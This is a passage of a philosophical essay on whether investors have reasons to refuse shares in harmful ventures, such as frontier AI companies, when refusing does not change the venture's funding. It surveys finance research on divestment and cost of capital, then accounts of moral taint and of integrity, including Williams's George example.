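# Refusing to invest when refusal changes nothing: moral taint, integrity, expression and frontier AI

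## Background: why refusing to invest usually changes little

Suppose a bank offers shares in a new venture to a pension trustee, who manages other people's retirement savings. She thinks the venture could seriously harm people who have no stake in it. She can decline, but another of the bank's clients will take the shares and the venture will still get its money. The usual argument for refusing is that it deprives a harmful business of capital. If her refusal doesn't do that, the question is whether she has any other reason to refuse.

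The trustee's possible reasons differ in whether they depend on results. A difference-making reason rests on a choice's effects, as when someone gives blood because a patient needs it. A non-consequentialist reason does not rest only on effects. Someone who keeps a promise to a dead friend, even though nobody would find out if she broke it, probably acts on a reason of this kind. Tracing where the money goes helps show why the trustee may need a non-consequentialist reason.

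### Where the money goes

A share is part of the ownership of a company, with a claim on the profits and usually a vote. When a company wants to raise money, it can issue new shares in what is called the primary market, where buyers pay the company. After that, investors trade the shares with one another in the secondary market, and the company is not a party to those trades.

Suppose a venture wants to raise $10 billion by issuing new shares. Investors bid for $13 billion, so the bank running the sale has to ration the shares. It offers the trustee's fund an allotment of $10 million, a thousandth of the total. She declines, and the bank passes the allotment to the next bidder on its list, who had asked for more than he got. The venture receives $10 billion, as it would have if she had accepted, and the only difference is who owns the $10 million of shares.

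Now suppose the fund already owns $10 million of the venture's shares and the trustee decides to sell them. The buyer's $10 million goes to the fund, and the venture gets no money whether the fund sells or keeps the shares. Theo Vermaelen, a finance professor at the business school INSEAD, argued in INSEAD Knowledge's *Doing Good by Investing in Sin* that if one investor sells shares in the gun maker Smith & Wesson on principle, someone without that principle buys them, and Americans buy as many guns as before. He allowed an exception for new share issues, where the money does reach the company. But as the first half of the example shows, that exception may matter little when other bidders are ready to buy.

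The finance economists Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier think it is misleading to compare selling shares to a consumer boycott, as people often do. A shopper who stops buying a product takes revenue away from the company unless another shopper steps in, but an investor can sell her shares only if someone else buys them.

Institutional investors are large investors, such as pension funds, university endowments, sovereign funds and church funds, that invest on behalf of others or for a purpose. The two main ways they can avoid a company they object to are exclusion, which is a standing rule against holding it, and divestment, which is the sale of shares they already own. Many funds never made a decision about the company because they own it through an index fund, which buys every company on a published list in proportion to its size. Index funds matter for the estimates below because they do not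 buy the shares that objectors sell.

### How far exclusion raises a company's cost of capital

Even a sale in the secondary market might affect the company indirectly. Berk and van Binsbergen (2025), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, consider two routes. First, the new owners might vote differently from the old ones, but this is unlikely to help, because the seller was concerned about the harm and the buyer presumably cares less. Second, the sale might raise the company's cost of capital, which is the return it must offer investors. The share price has to fall a little to attract buyers for the shares that objectors sell. A lower price for the same expected profits gives the new owners a higher expected return, and the company must match that return whenever it raises money again. Projects that would only just have paid for themselves no longer do, so the company grows more slowly.

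How much more slowly depends on the size of the price fall. In slides on the same work, Berk and van Binsbergen (2023) compare two versions of a textbook stock market. In one, all investors are alike. In the other, a fraction of them refuses to hold the shares of "dirty" companies. The gap between the return that dirty companies must offer and the return that clean ones must offer widens by approximately

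risk premium × dirty share × [γ ÷ (1 − γ)] × (1 − ρ²)

The risk premium is the extra yearly return that investors want for holding shares instead of a safe asset, historically about 6%. The dirty share is the part of the market's value that the objectors avoid. Gamma (γ) is the part of investors' wealth that objectors control, and rho (ρ) is the correlation between the returns on dirty and clean shares. The effect of refusing depends heavily on ρ. Clean and dirty American shares rise and fall almost together, with a correlation of 0.93, so investors who swap some of one for some of the other take on little extra risk, and a small extra return is enough to persuade them.

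When 27% of the market is dirty and objectors hold 2% of wealth, the formula gives 0.44 basis points, or 0.0044 percentage points. If that figure carried over to the invented venture, the venture would have to earn an extra $440,000 a year on its $10 billion. That would be the combined effect of every objecting investor in the country, including the trustee. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that objectors would need to hold over 80% of the market before divestment had a significant effect.

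They also looked for the effect in the share prices of companies that joined or left the FTSE4Good US index between 2002 and 2021. The index lists companies that pass a social-responsibility screen. Joining it was associated with a price rise of about 24 basis points, which they could not distinguish from zero. That is a one-off change in price, and the implied change in the yearly cost of capital is far smaller. The result doesn't rule out a modest effect, but it offers little support for a large one.

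The formula gives a small effect because few investors object. When Berk and van Binsbergen raise γ to 33%, the highest estimate they found, the effect becomes 10.6 basis points. In *Sustainable Investing*, Pastor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2024) use a different model and get nearly the same starting figure, 0.49 basis points, which rises to 24 basis points when they assume that half of all investors exclude. They warn readers not to conclude that divestment is ineffective in general.

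A more serious challenge concerns who buys the objectors' shares. In the textbook market, every other investor is willing to buy them. Cheng, Jondeau and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Green Investors on Stock Prices*, point out that index funds aren't, because they hold the whole market in fixed proportions. If objectors are 15% of investors and only a tenth of the rest trade freely, about 8.5% of investors have to absorb everything that the 15% sell, and they want a lower price for doing so. In that case, exclusion raises the most polluting companies' cost of capital by 18 to 24 basis points and lowers their share prices by 2.8% to 6.3%. With fewer objectors and more free traders, the effect on the cost of capital falls to 1 or 2 basis points. It rises to between 93 and 136 if the excluded companies are also heavily exposed to a common risk, such as a sudden tightening of climate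 policy, because the buyers then hold many shares that could all fall at once.

Researchers dispute whether only a tenth of the remaining investors trade freely. Cheng and colleagues rely partly on studies which suggest that big institutions hardly adjust their holdings when prices move. In *How (Not) to Identify Demand Elasticities in Dynamic Asset Markets* (2026), van Binsbergen, David and Opp argue that those studies measure the wrong thing. An investor who expects a price rise to last has no reason to sell, so her not selling reveals little about how she would respond to a rise she expected to vanish the next day. In one of their cases, the standard method recovers only 1/730 of investors' true responsiveness. If they are right, the low end of the range that Cheng and colleagues report looks better supported than the high end.

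Other models include the company's response. *The Effect of Green Investment on Corporate Behavior* (Heinkel, Kraus and Zechner, 2001) was the first of these. In its model, polluting companies can pay to clean up and so win back the investors who shun them, and some do so once the extra cost of capital exceeds the cost of reform. With realistic numbers, objectors had to hold more than 20% of funds before any company reformed, at a time when they held at most 10%. This threshold is much lower than 80%, but it marks the point at which the first company reforms, not the point at which exclusion makes a large difference to the cost of capital.

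Edmans, Levit and Schneemeier (2023), in *Socially Responsible Divestment*, model a single responsible investor who is big enough to move the share price of a company that wants to raise money for a harmful expansion. If she never buys, the shares are left to ordinary households, who dislike risk and pay less, so the company raises less and expands less. This effect weakens when a trader looking for underpriced shares buys half of the shares she leaves. Exclusion also gives the company no incentive to improve, because the investor shuns it whatever it does. They conclude that exclusion may be best for industries such as controversial weapons, where a company can do little to reduce the harm, and that elsewhere it may work better to hold shares in the companies that reform.

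Studies of actual returns differ widely in their results. Among those that Cheng and colleagues survey, Hong and Kacperczyk put the extra return on alcohol, tobacco and gaming shares at 250 basis points a year, while Teoh, Welch and Wazzan found that the boycott of companies doing business in apartheid South Africa had only weak effects on their share prices. The first figure probably overstates the effect of exclusion, because tobacco shares may also return more to compensate for the risk of lawsuits. Managers' beliefs point in the same direction as the larger estimates. *Climate Capitalists* (Oh, Huber and Gormsen, 2025) found that since 2016 green companies have thought their cost of capital a full percentage point lower. But that figure includes the effect of everything that lowers their cost of capital, and governments also grew more concerned about the climate in those years.

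Exclusion does sometimes restrain companies. Much of the disagreement is about whether the investors who stay out are large, and whether they are "marginal", meaning that their buying and selling helps to set the price. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a paper on Islamic investment screening, draws this condition from the literature. A trustee with $10 million is neither large nor marginal. Her refusal is most likely to matter in the primary market, when a venture is short of bidders. Edmans and colleagues say that their results also apply to venture capital for a start-up, and they describe a model by Landier and Lovo in which a company that loses one funder may fail to find another. Berk and van Binsbergen expect plenty of others to step in if the venture looks profitable. A trustee who quietly declines an allotment is also not running a public campaign, which might do more by hurting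 the company's brand. According to the EA Forum, the philosopher Will MacAskill has suggested that campaigns can work this way.

### A small chance of a large effect

Someone who cares only about effects can still reply that a small chance of a large effect matters. In the $10 billion sale, perhaps there is one chance in a thousand that the bidding is so finely balanced that losing $10 million makes the whole sale fail. The expected effect of declining is then a thousandth of $10 billion, or $10 million, just as if no other buyer had stepped in. And if the venture could cause a catastrophe, a far smaller chance of stopping it might outweigh the return that the fund gives up. The arithmetic is sound, but the one-in-a-thousand chance has no basis in a sale with $3 billion of unmet bids. It would suit a sale that is barely finding buyers. The trustee would also have to subtract the chance that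 her refusal makes things worse, for instance by passing the shares to a less scrupulous owner. The reply may well succeed for a thinly funded venture, but it is still a difference-making reason, so it gives her no reason to refuse where the chance really is nil.

### What could be left

Most real refusals mix motives. An investor may hope to hurt the company a little and also feel that she ought not to profit from it, and it is hard to tell which motive matters more. It helps to assume that refusing has no effect, so that the venture gets the same money on the same terms whatever the investor does. If some reason to refuse remains under that assumption, it also counts in ordinary cases, in addition to any effects. Otherwise, the case for refusing depends on the estimates above.

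Economists already allow for investors who refuse to invest regardless of the effects. Pastor and colleagues distinguish investors who care about the real-world results of their investments from those who want their holdings to match their moral values regardless of those results. They write that investors of the second kind, by divesting, rid themselves of the discomfort of the holding but do not improve the world for others. This may describe behaviour well, but it leaves open whether the discomfort has any moral basis. A trustee, who invests other people's savings, could hardly defend a refusal by saying that it made her feel better.

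Philosophers have proposed better reasons to refuse. Moral taint is a mark on a person's or institution's moral standing that comes from a connection with wrongdoing, even when they are not at fault. Integrity means acting in keeping with the commitments that make a person who they are, and standing by them before others. An expressive reason to refuse is that taking part would convey or embody an attitude, such as approval of the venture or indifference to the people it endangers.

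These ideas developed mostly in response to wrongs, but the trustee is worried about danger. A hazardous venture exposes others to a risk of serious harm, whether or not any harm has occurred and whether or not the risk is justified. For example, a company that builds a dam above a town puts the people downstream at some risk of drowning, even if the dam never fails and the town has every reason to want the electricity. This can be true without anyone having done anything wrong. By contrast, a company that ships people into slavery wrongs them on any account, however good its safety record.

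A hazard can also be a wrong. Dam builders who skimp on concrete, or who hide a survey that found a fault line, wrong the people downstream even before any flood. Whether a risk wrongs those who bear it seems to depend on things like their consent, the precautions taken, and their share of the benefits. Frontier AI companies develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anyone who thinks these systems could cause serious harm will consider the companies hazardous ventures, but needs a separate argument to show that they also do wrong. A trustee who is sure only that a venture is dangerous has not yet identified a wrong that could taint her or that she could refuse to take part in.

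## Moral taint: being marked by another's wrongdoing

Suppose the trustee's venture is the company with the dam above the town, and she learns that its managers hid a survey that found a fault line. She now knows that the managers did wrong, not only that the dam is dangerous. Her fund owns $10 million of the shares, a thousandth of the company. She had nothing to do with the survey, and selling the fund's shares would change nothing about the dam or the town. She may still feel that owning the shares has tainted her or the fund.

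Philosophers who write about moral taint think that a feeling like hers can be correct, though they disagree about what taint is and where it comes from. Most of them were thinking of people already connected to a wrong, such as the citizens of a criminal state, whereas an investor often still has to decide whether to become connected to it.

### From metaphysical guilt to moral taint

The idea goes back to the German philosopher Karl Jaspers, who lectured on his country's guilt soon after the Second World War. He distinguished four kinds of guilt. Criminal guilt comes from breaking the law, and a court judges it. Political guilt is the liability of all citizens, including those who opposed the regime, for what their state did, and the victor decides what that liability requires of them. Moral guilt concerns a person's own deeds, even those done under orders, and he judges it by his own conscience.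 Metaphysical guilt is the guilt someone feels for still being alive when he saw others murdered and did not risk his life to stop it, even if he would have died without saving anyone. Jaspers thought that only God could judge this guilt.

This is close to the trustee's problem, because the witness could not have changed anything. But Jaspers did not think the witness had picked up a stain from the murderers. Olson (2008) explains in *Metaphysical Guilt* that the guilt comes from a failure of solidarity with humanity as a whole, so it does not depend on any special tie to the killers. Jaspers also denied that a whole people could be morally guilty. Later writers introduced the idea that a mark can pass from a wrongdoer to his associates.

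According to Mellema (2008), in *Professional Ethics and Complicity in Wrongdoing*, Kwame Anthony Appiah was the first philosopher to work out the idea of moral taint, in *Racism and Moral Pollution* (1991). On Appiah's account, as Mellema describes it, people who took no part in a harm can be tainted by those who caused it. For example, the actions of the Nazis tainted ordinary Germans who were not responsible for the Holocaust. These Germans had no reason to feel guilty, since they had not done it, but it was appropriate for them to feel ashamed.

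Appiah applied this to investors. In the 1980s, campaigners urged shareholders to sell their stakes in companies that did business in South Africa. *Moral Contamination, Emotion, and the Global Anti-Apartheid Movement* (Manulak, 2024) describes how activists presented apartheid as a disease to be isolated. By Mellema's account, Appiah held that a shareholder in one of these companies was not responsible for the harm apartheid did, but that the people who practised it tainted her, so she lost some of her moral integrity. "Integrity" here seems to mean an unspoiled moral standing rather than living by one's commitments.

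In the South African case, two links connect the shareholder to apartheid. The shareholder owns part of a company, and the company does business in a country where other people enforce apartheid. Even if the company treated its own black workers well, its shareholders would apparently still be tainted, because the wrong is the regime's. If taint can pass along two links, it might pass along many more.

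Larry May connected taint with Jaspers in *Metaphysical Guilt and Moral Taint*, a chapter of his book *Sharing Responsibility* (1992). Hudson (1993), in *Collective Responsibility and Moral Vegetarianism*, explains that moral guilt is about what a person has done, while metaphysical guilt is about who she is. May thinks that who she is can make her responsible in a weaker sense, which falls short of wrongdoing but still deserves moral attention. This taint comes from membership of a group or community. As a guest on Philosophy Talk's *Tainted by the Sins of Our Fathers?*, May traced his interest in the question to his teenage years, when the Vietnam War made him ashamed.

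According to Marina Oshana's *Moral Taint* (2006), a person is tainted when something from outside enters and disfigures their character. This can happen through associations the person chose. Oshana also defends the more controversial claim that it can happen through bad luck, such as family history, to someone who was neither careless nor ill-intentioned. She thinks such a person should feel shame and try to atone.

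Mellema starts from Thomas Aquinas's list of nine ways to be complicit in someone else's wrong: commanding it, advising it, consenting to it, flattering the wrongdoer, sheltering him, taking part, keeping silent, failing to prevent it and failing to denounce it. People who command a wrong or take part in it usually share responsibility for the result, but people who only keep silent usually don't. In one of Mellema's examples, an employee boasts to a colleague that he has wrongfully obtained a disabled-parking sticker, and the colleague says nothing. The colleague is not responsible for the car in the disabled space, but Mellema suggests that he is tainted because he could have distanced himself from the wrong and didn't.

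A shareholder who knows about the hidden survey and says nothing seems to be in the colleague's position. Aquinas counts failing to prevent a wrong as complicity only when a person can prevent it and has a duty to. Her thousandth of the votes will not change the company's policy, so she is probably not complicit in this way, but she could speak up.

### What taint is not

Taint is different from guilt, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose a woman inherits a fortune and later finds out that her great-great-grandfather made it by shipping slaves. She isn't guilty of anything, since she wasn't alive at the time and didn't know where the money came from. Many people would still feel that something is wrong with her position, and if they are right, it is something other than guilt.

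Shame is a feeling, and taint is supposed to be a condition that makes the feeling appropriate. The heir's brother gets half of the money and learns the same facts but feels no shame. If his sister is tainted, so is he. A person can also feel shame without being tainted, as when a boy is ashamed of his parents' accent.

Taint differs from a bad reputation, which depends on what other people believe. Suppose a man holds shares in the dam company through an account that nobody will ever trace to him. His reputation is spotless, but if owning the shares taints people, it taints him too. His neighbour may lose friends over a false rumour that she owns some, without being tainted. A fund that sells shares to avoid bad headlines is acting on a difference-making reason, because the headlines are an effect of holding the shares. Taint would give the secret shareholder a reason to sell even though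 no headlines will appear.

A person is complicit in a wrong only through something she does or fails to do. A getaway driver is complicit in a bank robbery. The robber's sister, asleep at home, is not, though people might think the crime taints the whole family. Mellema (2016), in *Complicity and Moral Accountability*, argues that an accomplice must contribute to the wrong and that contributing is always blameworthy. If he is right, it is hard to call an investor complicit when she buys existing shares from another investor and the company gets nothing. Taint looks like a more promising objection to her purchase because it doesn't require her to contribute.

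Philosophers disagree about where complicity ends and taint begins. Christopher Kutz describes a pacifist who works on a project for the US Department of Defense. Mellema thinks her ties to the department may taint her with its weapons work, even if she is not accountable for the weapons. Kutz thinks she is accountable, because she intentionally takes part in what the department does. It is just as debatable whether a shareholder takes part, in Kutz's sense, in what her company does. If she does, the objection to her owning the shares is that she is complicit, and taint adds little to that objection.

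### The argument from taint

The argument against investing has three premises:

1. A connection with a wrong can mark someone who is not at fault.
2. Financing or owning a company that does wrong is a connection of this kind.
3. A person has a reason to avoid such a mark, or to remove it.

If all three claims are true, the trustee has a reason to turn down shares in the dam company, or to sell the ones she has, even though doing so won't affect the dam. Each claim is open to doubt.

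#### Is there really a mark?

Perhaps "taint" is only a vivid word for blame or shame. If the heir gives the whole fortune to the descendants of the people her ancestor enslaved, she no longer benefits from it and owes nothing. If she also feels at peace with what she has done, and nobody else knows about it, it is hard to say what any remaining taint would consist of.

The history of the idea gives some support to this suspicion. The French philosopher Paul Ricoeur, whose work Olson discusses, thought that people experienced evil as a stain before they experienced it as guilt. A stain can come from outside, whereas guilt concerns the misuse of one's own freedom. Ricoeur called the change a revolution. If he was right, belief in taint may be left over from a time when people did not clearly separate what they had done from what had touched them. One host of Philosophy Talk took the modern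 side, arguing that nobody should be held responsible for what others do. His co-host pointed out that the law can make parents liable when their underage child crashes a car. But this example shows only that a person may have to pay for something that wasn't her fault, as Jaspers thought German citizens had to, and not that she is marked by it.

A better reply is that shame makes sense for some people and not for others. It is easy to understand why the son of a man who ran a death camp is ashamed. A stranger with no link to Germany might be horrified by the same crimes, but he would seem confused if he were ashamed of them as the son is. Neither man is to blame, so blame can't explain the difference. Shame can't explain it either, since the question is why shame fits only the son. The son differs from the stranger in his connection with the wrongdoer, and "taint" can simply be a name for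 that kind of connection. The dissertation *Moral Emotion and Moral Understanding* (1998) is similarly modest. It treats taint as a metaphor that helps to explain guilt, shame and regret, and does not try to show that all blame rests on it.

On this reading the first premise is plausible, but it claims much less. It claims only that there is a tie that makes certain responses appropriate, not that there is a hidden stain. Someone who thinks the son's shame is understandable but mistaken will reject even that. *There Should Not Be Shame in Sharing Responsibility* (Oakberg 2016) opposes the place May gives to shame, but accepts that mass murders need the indirect contributions of many people. Mellema's example of the silent colleague doesn't help settle the matter, because the colleague was partly at fault and the premise is about people who were not.

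The trustee isn't much like the son, who did not choose his father. If she buys shares in the dam company after learning about the survey, any fault is her own. The first premise is useful to her before she buys, because if even an innocent owner would have something to be ashamed of, she has some reason not to become one.

#### Does taint spread to everyone?

The second premise is the most vulnerable of the three. If owning a thousandth of the dam company taints the trustee's fund, the wrong presumably also taints the people whose savings are in the fund, the shareholders and depositors of the bank that lent money for the concrete, the townspeople who buy the electricity, and the taxpayers who fund the agency that licensed the dam. The dam company is only one wrongdoer among thousands, so almost anyone with a pension or a bank account is connected to many wrongs. *The social creation of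 morality and complicity in collective harms* (Williams, 2018) examines a related charge, that the citizens of developed societies are complicit in large-scale harms such as climate change. Jaspers's version has no limit, since he thought that human solidarity makes each person co-responsible for every injustice in the world.

If taint spread without limit, it would be useless as a guide to investing. The trustee could sell her dam shares, but she would have to put the $10 million somewhere else, and the next company will have done wrong itself or will buy from suppliers that have. If everyone is tainted whatever they do, the taint of the dam shares gives her no particular reason to sell them.

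One reply is that taint fades with distance. The managers who hid the survey are guilty, and the directors who suspected and didn't ask are perhaps complicit. A shareholder is further away, and a customer of the bank is further still. This matches how people usually react, but the reply needs some way of measuring distance. Suppose a saver has $50,000 in an index fund, and the dam company makes up 0.02% of the index. She owns $10 of it. If taint is proportional to money, hers is trivial, but so is the taint of someone who buys a single share because he admires the managers' cunning. If it isn't, the saver may be as tainted as the trustee. Counting the intermediaries between an investor and the company is no better, since many large investors hold their shares through layers of funds.

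Another way to limit the spread is to say that only chosen ties taint. The trustee picked the dam shares, whereas the saver's employer may have enrolled her in the index fund without asking. But this restriction would still let taint spread through banks and electricity suppliers, since people choose those too. It would also exclude the heir and the ordinary Germans, whose cases were the main reason for thinking that taint differs from fault. Oshana would reject the restriction because she thinks that bad luck can also taint people. Accepting it makes the idea of taint clearer and easier to defend, but brings it close to ordinary responsibility for the company one keeps.

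A third limit is that a wrong taints only people who identify with the wrongdoers and think of them as "we", as May's emphasis on membership suggests. A family that founded the dam company and still talks about "our dam" would be tainted, but a trader who held the shares for an afternoon would not. But an investor could then avoid taint by caring less about what she owns. That seems backwards, because an investor who is indifferent to the survey is hardly less tainted than a founding family distressed by it.

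The defender can answer that identification can come with a role, whatever the person feels. A shareholder owns part of the company and has a vote, and the managers are supposed to run the company for her benefit. If hiding the survey saved $50 million, then $50,000 of that belongs in a sense to the trustee's fund. A customer of the bank that lent money for the concrete has neither a vote in the dam company nor a claim on its profits. This seems to be the best reason for treating ownership as a closer tie than most others, though it applies less well to lenders, who have no vote, and to savers in an index fund, who often cannot use theirs.

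Hudson suggests a different basis for the connection, in an argument about meat. He imagines spending three dollars on chicken wings every other week, and is convinced that no chicken suffers because of it, since the industry is far too large to respond to one customer. But it would have to respond if enough customers stopped together. Each customer therefore belongs to a group that could prevent a great deal of suffering and doesn't, and Hudson argues that this membership taints the customer unless he dissociates himself from the group.

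The argument may work better for shareholders than for people who buy chicken at a restaurant. A sceptic can doubt that restaurant customers are a group at all, since they have no way of making a decision together. Shareholders can vote at the company's annual meeting, and a majority could replace the directors who kept the survey secret. But the bidders in a sale of new shares are more like the restaurant customers, because they could stop the venture only if they all happened to refuse.

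This limits the spread of taint. The owner of a café where the dam workers eat does not belong to any obvious group that could have made the managers publish the survey. But taint still spreads too widely for the largest harms. Almost everyone belongs to a group that could do something about climate change by acting together. For harms like this, taint still gives an investor little help in choosing between companies.

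#### Does the mark call for withdrawal?

Even if owning the shares taints the trustee, it doesn't follow that she should sell them. Writers on taint mostly recommend other responses. Appiah thought shame was appropriate, and Oshana favoured atonement. Jaspers expected people who recognised their metaphysical guilt to become humbler, but he called the guilt indelible. Dimitrijevic, in *Moral responsibility for collective crime*, an essay on the former Yugoslavia, argues that collective responsibility has less to do with guilt than with a sense of duty towards the victims and their community.

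If the heir passes the fortune to a cousin to be rid of it, the descendants of the enslaved people are no better off, and she has given up the means of helping them. Similarly, if the trustee sells her dam shares, the town is still below the dam, the fund has its $10 million back, and somebody else owns the shares and perhaps bears the taint. She might do more to answer for the connection by keeping the shares and demanding that the company publish the survey and warn the town.

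But repair responds to a connection that already exists. If the trustee hasn't bought the shares yet, she has nothing to repair. Being able to apologise to the town later is no reason to buy them, just as being able to apologise for a broken promise is no reason to make a promise one can't keep. The third premise therefore supports exclusion more convincingly than it supports divestment.

For an existing holder, it matters whether the wrong is over. The slave trade that made the heir's fortune ended long ago, and she can acknowledge it sincerely while keeping some of the money. But the managers of the dam company are still hiding the survey from the town, so an investor who apologizes while collecting dividends doesn't sound sorry. She could make the apology credible by opposing the managers from within. Hudson notes that, according to some theorists, a member who sincerely tries and fails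 to change a group's course may escape her share of responsibility for what it does. If the same is true of taint, a shareholder who votes against the directors and publicly denounces them could clear herself without selling. One who can't or won't vote has a stronger reason to sell.

Even then, the reason may not be very strong. Hudson concludes that removing taint is morally desirable but not obligatory, because taint reflects a person's connections rather than a wrong she has committed. He compares removing it to acts that go beyond the call of duty. He also accepts that the case for dissociating oneself from a group gets weaker as the risk of harm from doing so rises. If the trustee can replace the dam shares with others that are just as good for her savers, a reason of this kind could be enough to justify selling. If selling would cost them $2 million, this reason would conflict with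 what she owes them, and a reason to do something optional does not usually outweigh a duty.

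## Integrity, clean hands and the charge of self-indulgence

The main problem with taint was that it seemed to spread to nearly everyone. A reason of integrity is more selective, because it depends on the investor's own commitments. A pacifist has a reason to avoid arms makers that her neighbour, a proud army veteran, may not have. An investor can also have a reason of integrity without proof of wrongdoing. If the trustee had spent her life campaigning against dams above towns, she might feel unable to buy shares in the dam company even if its managers had published every survey.

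Philosophers disagree about what integrity is, and much of their discussion goes back to an example about a job.

### George and the laboratory

The example comes from Bernard Williams's half of Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism for and against* (1973), a debate about whether the right act is the one with the best consequences for everyone's well-being. George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and can't find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that does research into chemical and biological warfare. George says he opposes such warfare. The older chemist replies that the laboratory's work will continue whatever George does. If George refuses, the job will go to a man without such scruples who will probably push the research along faster,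 which is partly why the older chemist wants George to take it.

A utilitarian would tell George to take the job, since his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams thinks this is the wrong answer, but he objects even more to how the utilitarian reaches it. If only outcomes matter, George is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. So if he turns the job down, he is responsible for the rival's faster research, and his decision depends on the ambitions of a man whose aims he rejects. The utilitarian also counts George's own opposition to the weapons, but only as an amount of satisfaction or distress to weigh against the salary and the strain at home.

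Williams thinks that this misunderstands what George's opposition is. He calls the aims that people build their lives around, such as a cause, a person or a career, commitments. George's opposition is a commitment and he makes his decisions from it, so he can't treat it as one satisfaction among others and drop it whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce more satisfaction overall. Williams argues that demanding this of George cuts him off from the convictions he acts on, and is therefore an attack on his integrity in the most literal sense.

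Williams rejects a possible utilitarian reply that George's misery in the laboratory could be bad enough to change the result. If taking the job is right, George's bad feelings about it are irrational by utilitarian standards, and a consistent utilitarian should give them little or no weight. George also feels revulsion because he thinks the work is wrong, and he doesn't regard it as an unpleasant experience like a headache.

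Williams did not conclude that people may always refuse to do what they find abhorrent. In his other example, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty villagers. If Jim shoots one villager, the captain will free the others. If he refuses, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Williams supposes that the utilitarian is probably right that Jim should shoot. But he argues that Jim can't settle the question just by counting deaths, because he also has to take seriously the difference between killing someone and leaving Pedro to do it. Williams gives no rule for telling cases like George's from cases like Jim's.

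### From the laboratory to the index fund

George would do the research himself, every working day, for an end he opposes. An investor's position is only partly like his, so it helps to change the case one step at a time.

Suppose George is better off now, and the laboratory asks him to lend it $50,000 for a new machine. Another lender is ready to make the loan if he refuses. George objects to the weapons as much as ever, and his money would pay for equipment to develop them. But the loan wouldn't take up his days or use his training, although he would need the laboratory to survive long enough to repay him. The case for saying yes is weaker too. The rival chemist would have worked harder on the weapons than George, whereas another lender's $50,000 would buy the same machine. Unless George could attach conditions to the loan, the only loss from his refusal would be the interest his household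 would have earned.

Suppose the laboratory belongs to a listed company, and George is thinking of buying $50,000 of its shares from another investor. None of his money would reach the laboratory, but his interests would conflict with his commitment, because he would get richer whenever the company won a contract for a new nerve agent. He might call the shares a hedge, since if the weapons business thrives he will have more to give to the campaign against it. That is coherent, and he might keep his integrity if he really gave the money away. If he only wanted the shares to go up, he would be hoping for the success of something he wants to abolish. The shares also carry votes, so it matters again who would own them in his place.

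Finally, suppose George owns only $5 of the company, through an index fund in his pension, like the saver with $10 of the dam company. He didn't pick the shares, he can't vote them, and a 10% rise in their price would earn him 50 cents. He still knows about the laboratory and objects to it, but little else remains of his original reason. To get rid of the $5 he might have to leave the pension plan, and opposing chemical weapons doesn't obviously require that. It might require it of someone who has given her life to the cause, since on Williams's view much depends on how central a commitment is to the person who holds it.

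George's causal distance from the weapons grows at each step, but that doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. As a researcher he would have to make the laboratory's aims his own for most of his waking life. As a shareholder he would only have to want it to prosper, and as a saver in an index fund he wouldn't have to want anything from it.

Mills and Saprai (2018), in *Commercial Boycotting and Conscientious Breach of Contract*, use integrity to defend refusals that change nothing. They discuss a journalist who boycotted his football club, Aston Villa, because of a new player's past racist language, though he admitted he didn't expect to make a difference. If only effective boycotts were justified, they argue, each person's permission to boycott would depend on what other customers did, so they base the permission on integrity instead.

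This also explains why people boycott some wrongdoers and not others. Everyone has a reason to avoid a company that uses slaves. But a vegetarian who thinks it cruel to breed animals for food has an extra reason to avoid a cosmetics company that tests on animals, because buying from it would be inconsistent with her vegetarianism. Similarly, George turned down a salary from the laboratory that his family badly needed, so it would be odd for him to collect dividends from it.

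Mills and Saprai think such a reason can justify even breaking a contract, which makes it fairly weighty. But they defend only a permission to refuse, so they don't show that anyone must. They also write about customers, who together keep a company in business, whereas people who trade its existing shares do not. Their point about consistency carries over best to shareholders, because it doesn't depend on where the money goes.

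### Private and public refusals

For Williams, people show integrity when they act from the commitments that are most deeply their own. On this view, if the trustee declines the bank's allotment and never mentions it again, she shows as much integrity as if she had announced her refusal. She has a reason to go public only if the commitment itself calls for it, as a campaigner's might.

Cheshire Calhoun argues in *Standing for Something* (1995) that integrity is mainly about a person's relations with others. People are trying to work out together what is worth doing, and a person of integrity treats her own best judgement as one that ought to matter to the others. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrity*, Calhoun lists ways of failing to do this, including lying about one's views, concealing them, recanting them under pressure and selling them out for rewards.

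The two accounts differ if the trustee misstates her reason for declining. Suppose the bank asks, and she says that the price was too high, when really she thinks the dam could drown people. She may have kept her integrity on Williams's account, since she acted on her commitment, but on Calhoun's she has hidden a judgement that the bank and its other clients could have considered. She would have done better to give her real reason, whether or not it persuaded anyone.

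Calhoun also thinks that a person of integrity respects other people's judgement. If the company's engineers offer to show the trustee their calculations and she refuses to look, she is behaving more like a fanatic than a person of integrity. Williams's account has difficulty explaining why fanatics lack integrity, because they are as faithful to their commitments as anyone. Calhoun can say that they lack respect for other people's judgement, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it is hard to say how much respect is enough. People also admire those who stood by their judgement when everyone around them disagreed.

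Calhoun's account is harder to apply to a refusal that nobody sees. Weithman (1995), reviewing her article, asks about a person who can read someone else's diary without being found out. That person's judgement about whether to read it may matter to nobody else, so it is unclear why integrity, as Calhoun understands it, should stop them. A saver who unticks a box on an online investment form is in much the same position. Calhoun could reply that the saver shows integrity if she would defend her choice to anyone who asked. That seems right, but it makes the audience hypothetical and brings the account closer to Williams's.

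Weithman also worries about Calhoun's examples, which include Galileo and Luther. Most people would need an inflated sense of their own importance to act as if their judgement mattered as much as Galileo's. The trustee could reasonably have a smaller audience in mind, made up of the bank, her fellow trustees and the savers whose money she looks after.

An investor can stand for a judgement, in Calhoun's sense, without refusing to invest. She could buy the dam shares, say openly that she thinks the dam is dangerous, and explain why she bought them anyway. If she honestly believes that buying them is acceptable, she has neither hidden her judgement nor acted against it. But speaking frankly at the annual meeting won't restore her integrity if she believes that nobody should buy them.

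### Clean hands at other people's expense

People who refuse to take part in wrongdoing, even when others will do it anyway, are often said to want clean hands. The older chemist could object that if George turns down the job, the weapons may arrive sooner, and their victims will suffer so that he can keep his hands clean.

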